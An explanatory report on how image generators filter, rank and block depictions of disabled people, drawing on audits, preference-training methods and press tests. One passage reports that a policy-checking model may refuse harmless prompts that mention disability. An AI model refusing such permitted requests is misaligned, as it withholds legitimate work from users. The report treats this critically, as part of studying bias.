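# Who should decide which depictions of disability an image generator rejects

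## Where an image generator rejects a picture of disability

An image generator is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT Images, Google's Imagen and Nano Banana, and models that anyone can download, such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's products generate 4 billion images a week. Developers choose in advance which kinds of picture a generator should favour and which it should never show. Those choices affect pictures of disabled people, whether or not the developers had disability in mind.

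### From prompt to picture

Most current generators use a method called diffusion. During training, the developer mixes random noise into a captioned picture and has the model estimate what the clean picture looked like. The mixture ranges from almost clean to pure noise, so the trained model can start with noise and a caption and work towards a picture in small steps. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so one prompt can yield many candidates.

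HiDream.ai describes one version of the sequence in *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026). A language model first rewrites the user's prompt to fill in the layout, the subject's attributes and the context that the user left vague. The generator takes this fuller text and a grid of noisy patches, estimates the clean patches and reassembles them into an image. Many other systems work on a compressed version of the image and decompress it at the end, a method that Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) calls latent diffusion.

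The rewriting step can determine part of the depiction before the generator produces the first patch. Someone who types "a blind person cooking" hasn't mentioned glasses, canes or eyes, but the rewriting model may fill in those details.

### Four points of rejection

Developers first remove some pictures from the training data. For Imagen 4, Google removed images that were unsafe, violent or low in quality. Some developers publish their cut-offs. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) drops any picture that scores below 60 on an automatic measure of visual appeal, or below 4.0 on another of image quality. The *HiDream-O1-Image* pipeline also discards a picture if its machine-written caption matches a preset list of sensitive terms.

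General-purpose tests like these can still affect some groups more than others. *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which automatic quality filters often removed data from marginalised groups because the filters relied on biased models. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with OpenAI's older generator, DALL·E 2. OpenAI removed violent and sexual images, found that this had introduced biases, and re-weighted the remaining data to compensate.

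Filtering training data can also weaken skills the filter was not meant to affect. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial filter that kept 43% of 1.18 billion image records. The model trained on those records was worse overall, and its score for drawing legible text fell from 0.52 to 0.12, so the developers abandoned the filter. They noticed the drop in legibility because they tested for it. A model could also lose the ability to draw hearing aids or white canes, which would go unnoticed unless someone tested for it.

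**Training on preferences.** Next, developers adjust the generator to people's tastes. A person looks at two images made from the same prompt and picks the better one, and the other becomes the "rejected" image. Developers train a separate model, the scorer, on many such choices to predict which image people would pick, then train the generator to produce images that score well.

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built a scorer from about 5 million votes that users of Arena, a site for comparing AI models, had cast on images from more than 100 generators. The votes captured general appeal, but the scorer largely failed to detect properties that votes seldom reflect, even one as basic as whether the picture contains every object the user asked for. When the team trained the generator FLUX.2-dev on preference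 scores alone, the scores kept rising, but the pictures soon stopped improving and then got worse. Since the scorer learned so little about missing objects from votes, it is unlikely to learn much from them about the details of a blind person's kitchen.

**Refusal of a prompt.** A developer can stop a request before the image generator draws anything. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that checks each request against company policy and refuses those it judges to be violations. Tian and colleagues cite research in which language models often classified sentences containing disability-related terms as negative or toxic. A policy check with the same tendency would refuse harmless prompts. OpenAI's card doesn't show whether this happens, because its safety tests used prompts written to provoke forbidden images and it doesn't report how often harmless prompts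 are refused by mistake.

The last check happens after the image is generated. In OpenAI's system, a monitoring model inspects the image and blocks it if it breaks policy. When OpenAI tested the generator GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst on deliberately difficult prompts, 77.0% ended in a safe image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced an unsafe image that would have got through.

OpenAI reports those results under headings such as sexual content, hate, violence, extremism and self-harm, none of which is specific to disability. A picture that mocks disabled people might fall under "hate", but a merely ignorant one would probably pass. Google DeepMind lists "representation" among the things it evaluates for its newer generator, Nano Banana 2, but that evaluation tests the model and does not filter individual pictures.

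The word "rejected" covers two different events. An image may be *ranked below* another, which makes the generator gradually less likely to produce pictures like it. Both images in the comparison may be good, or both bad. An image may also be *blocked* by a filter because it breaks a rule, regardless of how it compares with other images, and the user never sees it. Data filtering resembles both, because the developer removes a photograph outright but the user sees only a shift in what the generator tends to draw. Anyone collecting judgments should keep the two senses separate, because a vote that one picture is better than another does not justify blocking the lower-ranked one everywhere.

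### A blind person cooking

Suppose that the prompt "a blind person cooking" produces three candidates:

- **A** shows a cook at a stove with raised dots on the dial, finding the right setting by touch.
- **B** shows a cook wearing a blindfold.
- **C** shows a cook chopping onions, with no sign of blindness anywhere in the picture.

B, the blind cook in a blindfold, is the easy case. Sighted people wear blindfolds to stop seeing, so a blind cook has no use for one. In *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026) made 119,680 images with 17 generators, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-1-mini and the first Nano Banana, both of which now have successors. Blindfolds repeatedly appeared as a marker of blindness. The paper explains this with a social science theory that people stereotype a group by recalling the features that most distinguish it from everyone else, then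 picturing the whole group that way. By that logic, a blindfold is an efficient symbol because viewers immediately take it to mean "cannot see", but it misrepresents how blind people live.

An automatic check may even favour B. Lichtenberg and colleagues sorted their images into ten clusters by appearance and used CLIPScore, a common measure, to score how closely each image matched a text naming the disability. The clusters marked by wheelchairs or blindfolds had the highest averages, between 0.20 and 0.24, while the cluster that contained cooking scenes averaged 0.16. The clusters differ in many other ways, so this is only a hint of how A would score against B. But it suggests that how well an image matches its prompt is a poor measure of how well it depicts blind people.

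Picture C is a harder case. In the same study, cooking images from "blind" and "deaf" prompts clustered with those from prompts that mentioned no disability, which suggests that pictures like C are common. One can call that erasure, because the user asked for a blind person and got a cook with nothing to show that they are blind. The disability organisations that worked with Thieme and colleagues took a similar view, rating generated images "bad" or "very bad" when they could not recognise the disability.

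But C may also be accurate. According to the same paper, identifying someone as blind in an image often takes an external sign, such as a cane, and many people put the cane away in their own kitchen. Thieme and colleagues also review research on avatars, which found that people differ over whether to show a disability at all. Some treat it as central to who they are, while others play it down, always or in certain company, to "present a capable self".

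Nothing in C is wrong, so somebody has to adopt a rule for whether to reject it. Requiring a visible sign of blindness would exclude C and teach the generator to put a cane or dark glasses on every blind person it draws. Rejecting only errors would keep C, but blind people may then disappear from pictures of cooking. It might be more sensible to consider the whole batch and accept C as long as some of the other pictures resemble A. Pairwise votes and output filters cannot currently apply that rule, because a vote compares only two pictures and a filter checks only one.

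### What disability is, and how pictures get it wrong

People who disagree about the three cooks often do so because they disagree about what disability is. The *medical model* places disability in the body, so the cook is disabled by a lack of sight, and the proper response is treatment or care. The *social model*, which British disability activists developed in the 1970s, separates the impairment (not seeing) from the disability, which is the disadvantage people create when they design the world for sighted users. On that view, an oven with a flat touchscreen disables the cook, and adding a few raised dots mostly fixes the problem. Critics of the social model, many of them disabled, answer that pain and fatigue would remain in even the most accessible kitchen.

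Candidate B is close to the crudest form of the medical model because it shows only the missing sight. Candidate A shows the cook and the kitchen together, which fits the definition of disability that Lichtenberg and colleagues borrow from the scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson, "a relationship between bodies and their environments". Including technology in a picture doesn't guarantee that it reflects the social view. Tian and colleagues use the philosopher Ashley Shew's term *technoableism* for the belief that technology should eliminate or correct disability and that this is obviously desirable. A picture of a cook whose futuristic goggles have restored her sight would be an example.

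Thieme and colleagues summarise three stock types of disabled people that film, advertising and news used well before image generators existed. The first is the object of pity or charity, and sometimes of humour, such as a blind cook alone in a dim kitchen, waiting for help. The second is the hero who overcomes impossible odds, even when the person is only making soup. The third, and perhaps the most common problem, is the invisible person, because disabled people are so often missing from pictures of ordinary life. All three types reflect how other people see disability, and audits have found that generators trained on such pictures reproduce them.

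Researchers call the damage *representational harm*, meaning harm from how a group is portrayed rather than from denying its members something such as a job or a loan. It includes stereotyping, demeaning and erasing a group, and Lichtenberg and colleagues add that it limits people's control over their own depiction. The two kinds of harm can be connected, since an employer who has only seen blind people portrayed as helpless may not think of hiring one as a cook.

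People divide along similar lines over vocabulary. "People with disabilities" puts the person before the condition, and the United Nations uses this form in its disability convention. Many who prefer "disabled people" hold to the social model, in which society disables people, or regard disability as an identity that the wording need not separate from the person. Preferences also vary by place and by condition. In Thieme and colleagues' project, a Kenyan organisation chose "people of short stature" and an American one chose "people with dwarfism". Researchers differ too. Lichtenberg and colleagues use "disabled person" in their basic test prompt, while Tian and colleagues use "person with a disability".

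### Who asks, who answers, and who uses the answer

The picture alone cannot settle a case like C, so the rule depends on whose judgment a developer collects and how. The main methods of collecting it differ in three ways.

| Method | Who sets the question? | Who answers it? | Who controls the use of the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd labelling | The company or researchers | Paid annotators, usually recruited without regard to disability | The company or researchers |
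| Participatory elicitation | Largely the company or researchers | Disabled people | Largely the company or researchers |
| Community-led elicitation | Disabled people or their organisations, at least in part | Disabled people or their organisations | Open to negotiation |

In crowd labelling, a worker might see two candidates side by side and click on the better one within seconds. Thieme and colleagues object that such tasks come with little or no context, and that annotators' own views enter the data without anyone knowing whose they were. Arena's voters are website users rather than hired annotators, but they also answer a question someone else set.

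Developers can also leave people out of the first two columns. Ban and colleagues supplemented their votes with a checklist. One AI model wrote 182,000 yes-or-no questions about 10,000 prompts, and another answered them during training. For the blind cook, such a checklist might well include the question "Is the cook blind?" A model can answer yes only if the picture shows some sign of blindness, so C would lose marks, and no particular person would have made that decision about erasure.

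Participatory elicitation changes who answers the questions. Blind people might rate each picture of a cook from 1 to 5 for respectfulness, but if they think the main problem is that the cook never appears as a paid professional, the form gives them no way to say so. Thieme and colleagues cite a review which found that most AI projects consult the people they affect in this limited way, often only once and only about their preferences.

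Community-led elicitation starts earlier, with the choice of what to judge. In the researchers' project, three disability organisations decided which themes mattered and which words to use, and collected photographs to match. Other stages were less community-led. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, chose the rating scale and the three generators, and removed clearly offensive images before the organisations saw the rest. On the third question, the organisations agreed to publish their photographs openly, and the paper presents their ratings as signals for "potential downstream tasks", such as training an automatic evaluator. It does not commit any developer to rejecting pictures that the organisations rated badly.

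## What audits find in generated pictures of disabled people

To audit an image generator, researchers choose a list of prompts in advance, generate many pictures from each one, and have people or software judge the results. Audits are the best evidence of which pictures somebody might want to reject. But the judges vary widely between audits, and in the largest audit no disabled person judged any of the pictures.

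There are three kinds of failure. An *error of fact* is something that could not exist or work as drawn, such as a white cane that ends at knee height, when its user needs the tip on the ground ahead. A *stereotype* is a depiction the generator produces again and again. One picture of an old man in a wheelchair is fine, but it is a problem if the word "disabled" produces him nearly every time. *Erasure* means that disability is missing from a picture when the user asked for it, from an edited photograph that used to show it, or from pictures of ordinary life in general. A reviewer can establish an error from one picture, but needs a batch to detect a stereotype and something to compare the picture with, such as the prompt or the original photograph, to detect erasure.

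### The old man in the manual wheelchair

In *They only care to show us the wheelchair*, Mack (2024) asked 25 disabled people in eight focus groups about generated pictures of disabled people. Participants repeatedly saw the same "reductive archetypes" for each disability. According to the summary by Tian and colleagues, the people in the pictures often looked sad or lonely and varied little in age, gender or race. Sometimes the equipment was easier to see than the person using it. Participants also objected to how much rewording it took to get varied pictures.

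Focus groups can show that a kind of picture bothers people, and why, but not how often a generator produces it. Tevissen (2024) measured some of these frequencies in *Disability Representations*. He gave four generators the prompts "a disabled man" and "a disabled woman", then had annotators answer a few fixed questions about each picture: whether the person was in a wheelchair, whether the wheelchair was manual, whether the person looked older than 40, and whether the person looked sad. Annotators could also answer "hard to say".

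Wheelchairs appeared in at least 98% of the pictures from every generator, and nearly all of them were manual. Age and mood varied more:

| Generator | Pictures per prompt | Looks over 40 (man / woman) | Looks sad (man / woman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL Turbo | 2,000 | 98.7% / 61.5% | 52.3% / 9.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 50 | 92% / 72% | 62% / 40% |
| Midjourney v6 | 50 | 70% / 54% | 78% / 78% |
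| DALL·E 3 | 50 | 16% / 16% | 0% / 0% |

Tevissen concludes that most of the pictures show old, sad people in manual wheelchairs. The finding about wheelchairs is beyond dispute. "Old" is weaker, because 40 is a low threshold for old age, and "sad" doesn't fit the women generated by SDXL Turbo or anyone generated by DALL·E 3. Tevissen also doesn't say who the annotators were, so it is unclear whether any of the people judging sadness were disabled.

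In *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied the focus groups' topic using an object detector, a program that lists the things it recognises in a picture. Nearly 100% of their pictures of "a person with a disability" contained a wheelchair. More specific prompts produced other recurring images. "Cerebral palsy" mostly produced young boys, and "a chronic illness" often produced people in hospital beds with their faces covered.

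All of these generators are now old. In a February 2026 paper, Tian and colleagues also tested old ones, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and DALL·E 3, on pictures made in July 2025, but they measured the default more finely. They made 100 pictures per generator from each of four prompts: a person with a disability, a person with mobility impairment, a blind person and a deaf person. They then used CLIP, the model behind the CLIPScore measure, to turn each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures with similar content get similar embeddings, and a similarity of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction.

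If a generator treated the three specific disabilities equally, the general pictures would resemble each of them about as much. To test this, Tian and colleagues took the general pictures' similarity to one group and subtracted their average similarity to the other two. For mobility impairment, the paper's averages give:

- SDXL: 0.901 − ½(0.808 + 0.823) ≈ 0.086
- DALL·E 3: 0.844 − ½(0.800 + 0.794) ≈ 0.047

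Both results are above zero, so both generators leaned towards depicting mobility impairment when the prompt named no particular disability, and SDXL leaned further. The units have no everyday meaning, and embeddings are also affected by colour and lighting, so comparing the two results is more useful than reading either number alone.

DALL·E 3 did better still in Ertman's (2025) master's thesis, *Disability Portrayals in Artificial Intelligence Text-to-Image Generation*, which reports a wide range of disabilities in 50 pictures of a "person with a disability". Tevissen, by contrast, found a wheelchair in 98% to 100% of DALL·E 3's pictures of "a disabled man" or "a disabled woman". The wording of the prompts may explain the difference, or OpenAI may have changed the hidden rewriting of prompts between the two audits. Either way, an audit's result applies to particular wording at a particular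 time, so one good score offers little reassurance.

INCLUDE-BENCH, the July 2026 audit by Lichtenberg and colleagues, covers far more wordings. Its 352 prompts start from "Photo of a person" and "Photo of a disabled person" and vary the impairment, the person's age, gender or race, the place (a museum, a café, home) and the activity (reading, chatting, walking). Each of 17 generators made 20 pictures per prompt, and all 17 still defaulted to wheelchairs for "disabled" and "mobility impaired". The paper gives a 2026 date for only one of them, FLUX.2-dev, so the result shows that this default lasted through the models of 2025 but is weak evidence about the newest ones.

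Lichtenberg and colleagues also had an AI model, Qwen3-VL, estimate the age, gender and race of the people shown. Older white women appeared 11.4 times as often in pictures of "disabled" people as in pictures from prompts that mentioned no impairment, and 19.6 times as often for "mobility impaired". For young white women, the ratios were 0.31 and 0.22. The first two ratios need careful interpretation, because a group that rarely appears in the comparison pictures can reach a high ratio with few appearances. The direction of the differences is still clear enough, and it matches what Tevissen's annotators saw in older generators.

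The pictures with wheelchairs were also the most alike. The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, which is based on comparing every picture in a set with every other and is roughly the number of distinct kinds of picture in the set. Twenty identical pictures would score 1, and twenty with nothing in common would score 20. (The score is exp(−Σ λ ln λ), where the λs are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, scaled to add up to 1.) Of the ten clusters of similar-looking pictures, the two with wheelchairs had the lowest scores, at 1.96 each, and the highest score was 2.86.

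### What developers' countermeasures changed

DALL·E 3's results differ from those of the other models in Tevissen's table, and he suspected that OpenAI was adding hidden text to users' prompts. The young, cheerful people it drew were often exaggeratedly strong. In all his tests of the model, he found only one child and only one disabled person without a wheelchair. Tevissen asked whether replacing one bias with another solves anything. It solves part of the problem, since a muscular man smiling in a wheelchair is not an object of pity, but he is close to the other stereotype, the hero who overcomes everything.

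Tian and colleagues looked at this more closely by comparing DALL·E 3 with SDXL. OpenAI had filtered DALL·E 3's training data, blocked some prompts and outputs, and had ChatGPT rewrite requests, partly to make groups of people more diverse when the prompt didn't specify who was in them. SDXL's developers did much less, mainly filtering out sexual content. With each generator, the researchers made 100 pictures of people with each of three mental disorders (depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder), and they compared these with the earlier pictures of blind, deaf and mobility-impaired people. A program called BLIP answered questions about each picture in single words, such as "calm" or "sad", and a second program classified each word as positive, neutral or negative. The table gives the share of negative answers to the question about overall mood.

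| Pictures of people with | SDXL | DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental disorders | 99.3% | 88.0% |
| Physical or sensory disabilities | 34.3% | 62.7% |

The gap between the two groups is 25 percentage points in DALL·E 3, down from 65. The pictures of mental disorders improved a little, but most of the narrowing came from gloomier pictures of blind, deaf and mobility-impaired people. The paper's discussion credits DALL·E 3 with more positive pictures of physical and sensory disabilities, but BLIP's answers indicate the opposite on all three questions the team asked, about the setting, the overall mood and the person's emotion.

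The team then asked three non-disabled people, recruited through the survey site Prolific, to choose the more negative picture in each of a series of pairs. When the pairs compared the two generators' pictures of mental disorders, the raters chose DALL·E 3's in 66 of 93 judgments, although BLIP had given more negative answers about SDXL's. Tian and colleagues think that BLIP responded to faces, while people noticed the dark rooms and isolated figures that DALL·E 3 often drew. They conclude that stronger countermeasures may amplify stereotypes by adding exaggerated detail.

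The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. One rater chose DALL·E 3 in 27 of 31 pairs, but the other two chose it in 19 and 20, which could easily be chance. The raters' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.27, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The two tests also measured different things. BLIP classified each picture as negative or not, and nearly all of SDXL's were already negative, so unlike a comparison of pairs, it could not show that one gloomy picture was worse than another. The two generators differ in training data and design as well as safeguards, so this comparison can't show which difference produced the darker rooms.

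A more reliable result came from pairs comparing a mental disorder with a physical or sensory disability. Raters called the picture of the mental disorder more negative in 46 of 48 judgments for SDXL and 41 of 48 for DALL·E 3. Some sadness might be fair in a picture of depression, but people with depression also have good days and work in well-lit offices, and the generators seldom showed this.

### Why a text-match score can reward a stereotype

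The wheelchair and blindfold pictures also got INCLUDE-BENCH's highest CLIPScores. The reason lies in how the score works.

CLIP was trained on many pictures paired with captions. It converts a picture into a list of numbers, the embedding **I**, and a text into another, **T**. The CLIPScore is **I** · **T**, the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is high when similar pictures tend to come with captions similar to the text. Photographers are likely to mention disability in a caption when a wheelchair fills the frame, but unlikely to mention it when a woman with a hearing aid is chairing a meeting. So the text "a disabled person" probably ends up close to pictures of wheelchairs, and the picture of the woman close to "a meeting". CLIP has no separate definition of disability that could correct for this.

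The effect follows the pattern one would expect from a stereotype. Pictures of "disabled" and "mobility impaired" people matched their texts better and varied less than pictures of blind, deaf and mute people. A developer who generated twenty candidates and kept the one with the best score would tend to keep the most recognisable picture, which is the type Mack's participants were tired of.

Lichtenberg and colleagues scored each picture against a text that named only the disability, such as "photo of a blind person". A picture of a blind person cooking therefore scores lower because it shows cooking, as well as for any missing cane, which may be why pictures of activities scored lowest. The low-scoring clusters also contained many pictures from prompts that mentioned no disability, and those should match badly. A better-controlled test would take two pictures of the same blind cook in the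 same kitchen, add a blindfold to one, and compare the scores. The clusters give good reason to run that test before anyone relies on such a score.

The same difficulty affects a second measure in the paper. Psychologists often describe stereotypes by how warm and how competent a group seems. The researchers used CLIP to score each picture on both traits by placing it between texts such as "confident" and "lazy". Pictures of disabled and mobility-impaired people scored lower on both than pictures of non-disabled people, and adding an activity to the prompt raised their competence scores. But CLIP may itself associate wheelchairs with incompetence, in which case it would give even a dignified picture a low score. Lichtenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the models they used as judges carry biases from their training.

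Newer automatic judges look at a picture and describe it in sentences. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a way to test them. The researchers ask a model to describe the person in a picture, then ask again, adding that the person may have a disability. A second AI model compares the two descriptions and looks for stereotypes or unwarranted assumptions in the new one. This isolates the effect of mentioning disability on the judge. However, the second model never sees the picture, so if only the new description mentions a hearing aid, it cannot determine whether the first model invented it or overlooked it the first time.

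### Disability that disappears

Every audit described so far named a disability in at least some of its prompts, and none of them can show how rarely disabled people appear when nobody asks for them. A blog post about an early preview of OpenAI's DALL·E, *disability and dalle*, gives a rough idea. Its author ran more than 800 prompts, not all of them about people, and never got a visibly disabled person without asking for one. The prompt "a disabled person" then produced wheelchairs in all 12 pictures. This is one person's informal experience with a generator that is now obsolete, but the method is sound and takes little effort. An audit could request a teacher, a crowd or a family dinner a few hundred times and count how often visibly disabled people appear.

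Disability can also disappear when the user does ask for it. Ertman asked DALL·E 3 for a "doctor with a disability" and got one in 92% of 50 pictures. Almost all of these doctors had physical disabilities, a few had sensory ones, and none had cognitive, developmental or mental ones. When he asked for a doctor with a disability and a patient without one, the doctor was not disabled in 64% of the pictures, and the patient was disabled in 70%. Adding a patient to the prompt tended to move the disability from the doctor to the patient. An object detector that only checked these pictures for signs of disability would miss this error.

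The most recent tests used photographs of real people. Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) reports that BBC Wales gave five AI tools photographs of people with visible differences, such as scars, birthmarks and skin conditions, and told each to "make this person normal". ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the differences and left hair and clothing alone. Claude and Meta AI refused, with replies about identity and representation. Gemini then refused to edit a second photograph, while ChatGPT and Grok complied again.

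The tests are small, and the article names the tools but not the versions of the models behind them. But the tests used products the public had in October 2026, and anyone can compare an edited face with the original without special expertise. Not everyone with a scar or a birthmark is disabled, but like the pictures of miraculous cures, the edit presents a body as a fault to be corrected.

Whether a tool should refuse is less obvious than the coverage implies. An adult who asks for a scar to be removed from their own portrait might reasonably resent a lecture on representation, but a tool usually can't identify whose portrait it is. That mattered in the case that preceded the BBC's tests. Wetherill (2026), in *Katie Piper calls out Grok AI*, reported in July that people had asked Grok to make Piper, a British television presenter who survived an acid attack in 2008, "look normal". Piper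 hadn't requested the edits, and she objected publicly.

A tool that removed a difference without being asked would be worse. Rhiannon Morgan, from Bridgend in Wales, has a rare genetic condition that makes her skin blister and affects her mobility. Tech Times UK reports that a workplace newsletter printed her photograph with the redness and hard skin on her hands smoothed away, after someone had reportedly used AI only to rearrange the pictures. The design company Canva replied that it doesn't retouch photographs automatically and was investigating. Nobody has yet established what happened, but the case is a reason to test layout and enhancement tools for unrequested changes, which BBC Wales's instruction could not reveal.

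### Counting features and asking disabled people

Anyone can repeat a feature-counting audit on next year's generators, and a count across 119,680 pictures will reveal a tendency that 25 people could only suspect. But someone has to decide beforehand what to count. Tian and colleagues based their test of the default on disabilities with visible signs and left out chronic illness. Lichtenberg and colleagues excluded cognitive and intellectual disabilities for the same reason, although they cite American figures in which cognitive disability is the most common type, at 13.8% of adults, ahead of mobility impairments at 12.2%. The largest audit therefore doesn't cover the largest group of disabled people. A generator can also leave this group out most easily, because few viewers would notice that they were missing.

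Errors of fact are another problem for counting. When Abdel Magid and colleagues asked for people with "a limb difference", their detector kept listing sticks alongside shorts. The detector had flagged something odd, but a person had to look at the pictures to work out what it was. They showed rough, branch-like sticks, which the researchers think may have been generated as crutches, though nobody could have leaned on them. Often a detector would miss such errors entirely. It would still label a wheelchair with no push rims a "wheelchair", while someone who pushes one every day would probably see the fault immediately.

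Other errors look right to most viewers because they reflect a common misconception. In NDTV's *Now AI Being Used To Make 'Fetishised' Images Of Women With Disabilities*, a British influencer called Mio objects that AI pictures spread the false belief that people with albinism have red eyes. An annotator who shares that belief would rate the red eyes as accurate and might mark down a picture without them. Adding more annotators who share it would make the wrong rating look more certain.

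Asking disabled people avoids some of these problems, but it matters who chooses the prompts. In a typical study, the researchers choose them and the participants react to the results. In *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI* (Bennett, Kane and Harrington, 2025), 21 people with disabilities, health conditions or access needs wrote and edited prompts on topics they chose, in the words they preferred. They raised harms related to the intersection of disability, race and class that earlier work had not discussed. According to later papers, they also complained that the generators defaulted to white people, drew some situations that were inaccurate or unsafe, and failed to depict certain conditions at all.

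A fixed checklist misses problems such as unsafe situations, because nobody writes the question "Could this person get hurt doing that?" until a participant points at a picture and explains the danger. Once participants have identified a problem, software can sometimes measure it. For instance, INCLUDE-BENCH could later express the complaint about whiteness in ratios. Starting with software works less well, because a count of wheelchairs doesn't show whether wheelchair users mind the pictures or what they would put in their place.

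Twenty-one people are too few to establish a generator's failure rate, and people with a condition that nobody in the group has may go unheard. Letting participants write their own prompts also makes it harder to compare two generators fairly, since each may have received different requests. A sensible audit would first collect prompts and complaints from disabled people, then test those at scale. Bennett and colleagues had a similar approach in mind, and offer the categories of wording their participants used as material for larger evaluations.

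Their participants also tried rewording their prompts, the usual advice to anyone who dislikes a generated picture, but this was largely ineffective at improving the depictions. Mack, Jiang and colleagues, in *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images*, have studied how an interface might help users recognise stereotypes. But a user who recognises a stereotype and can't remove it by rewording the prompt can do little except discard the picture and try again, and the next person to type the same prompt will get much the same picture. A lasting correction has to come from the people who train and filter the generator.

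## How chosen and rejected images train a model

Developers make most such corrections with chosen/rejected pairs, each consisting of two images for the same prompt, one labelled as preferred. If several people judged the same pair, the developer combines their answers, often by majority vote. The developer then trains a scorer on the results and uses its predictions to change the generator. Nobody can tell from the changed generator whose preferences it reflects or what their reasons were.

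### From votes to a score

Scorers usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for ranking things by comparing them two at a time. The model gives each image a number, r, and the gap between two numbers determines how often people should prefer one image to the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two images with equal scores each win half the time. An image that leads by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 2 wins 88%. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change these percentages, because the formula uses only differences. The scores therefore rank images but don't set a level below which an image is unacceptable.

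Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, trained a scorer of this kind. Their annotators ranked between four and nine images for each prompt, and a full ranking of nine images gives 36 pairs. For each pair, the training penalty was −ln P(chosen beats rejected). The penalty was 0.31 if the scorer gave the chosen image a 73% chance of winning, and 1.31 if it gave 27%. Training adjusts the scorer to reduce the total penalty.

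In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) used an equivalent formula for their scorer, PickScore, and counted a tie as half a vote for each image. They started with a version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, and adjusted it until its scores fitted people's votes. CLIP-based scores tend to favour depictions of disability that include wheelchairs or blindfolds. A scorer built on CLIP could inherit that tendency, and votes on landscapes and fantasy portraits would do little to correct it.

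Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore, which was trained on the votes, often chose more attractive images than CLIP did, and that these images were sometimes less faithful to the prompt. Such a scorer could give a high score to an attractive picture of a cook with no sign of blindness, even if the prompt asked for a blind cook.

### From a score to a changed generator

The simplest way to use a scorer is to generate many images, score them all and show the user the best. Xu and colleagues tested this with 64 images per prompt. The method works, but it takes a lot of computation and leaves the generator unchanged.

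They also used their scorer to train the generator directly. Their generator made each image in 40 steps, and they found that scores meant little during the first 15 but became reliable after about 30. So they stopped the process at a random point in the last ten steps, had the generator estimate the finished picture, scored the estimate, and adjusted the generator to raise that score. They mixed in some of the original training to keep the generator from overfitting to the score.

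Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without a separate scorer. The developer makes two copies of the generator, freezes one and trains the other on the pairs. In its original form, which researchers devised for language models, the penalty for each pair is:

−ln σ( β × [ ln(p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)) − ln(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)) ] )

Here p is the probability that the copy in training would produce an image, and p₀ is the frozen copy's probability of producing the same image. σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley–Terry formula, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and β times the bracket takes the place of the difference in scores. The penalty falls when the ratio p/p₀ rises for the chosen image relative to the rejected one. A higher β keeps the trained copy closer to the frozen one.

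A diffusion model cannot easily calculate the probability of a finished image, so the version for images uses errors in estimating noise instead. *A Benchmark for Text-to-Image Alignment and Kernelized Direct Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Borah and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps. The developer adds random noise to the chosen and rejected images, and both copies of the generator estimate what noise was added. Training rewards the new copy if its improvement over the frozen copy is larger for the chosen image than for the rejected one. After many pairs, the generator gets better at producing images like the chosen ones and relatively worse at producing images like the rejected ones.

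The label doesn't record why an image was rejected. If a picture of a blind cook is rejected because of the blindfold, the label counts equally against the blindfold, the apron and the colour of the tiles. Training can isolate the blindfold as the problem only through other pairs, in which the apron and the tiles appear about as often in chosen images as in rejected ones. A developer who has few pairs about blindness can't count on that.

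### Who cast the votes

Much of the public research on image preferences relies on three collections of votes from 2023, and none of the projects behind them reports whether any of the voters were disabled.

| Collection | Who labelled | What they did | What the project reports about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 6,394 users of a web app | Wrote a prompt, then picked the better of two images or declared a tie | Anonymous user numbers |
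| ImageReward | Annotators from a labelling company | Rated images for match, fidelity and overall quality, ticked boxes for problems, then ranked them | Education: 95.8% had at least a college education |
| Human Preference Score v2 | 57 contractors, including 7 checkers | Ranked images by appeal and by match to the prompt | Gender, age, education and employment |

Kirstain and colleagues found their users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. They argue that these users make better judges than paid workers, because someone who wrote a prompt knows what they had in mind. Their own test supports this. Friends and colleagues who tried to predict the users' choices scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing, so people are evidently poor at guessing which picture a stranger wanted. By the same reasoning, a wheelchair user who asks for a picture of a wheelchair user is a better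 judge of the result than a stranger, but the data don't show which users were wheelchair users.

ImageReward gave annotators much more detailed instructions, some of which could work against accurate pictures of disabled people, though nobody seems to have intended that. They had to mark "abnormally shaped body parts" as a fault. This made sense in 2023, when generators often drew six fingers or a third leg, and annotators found body problems in about 21% of the images. But someone who follows the instruction literally would also mark down an accurate picture of a person with a limb difference. Annotators could also flag any picture that caused them "psychological discomfort", and some people feel discomfort at the sight of a scarred face.

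The same instructions did mention disability. One box covered images that demean a protected group, and the listed groups included people with physical or mental disabilities. Annotators didn't tick that box for any image. There may have been no such images, since the prompts came from a general collection in which disability may rarely have come up. Or the annotators may not have recognised demeaning images when they saw them. The count doesn't show which explanation is right, so it shouldn't be cited as evidence that the images were harmless.

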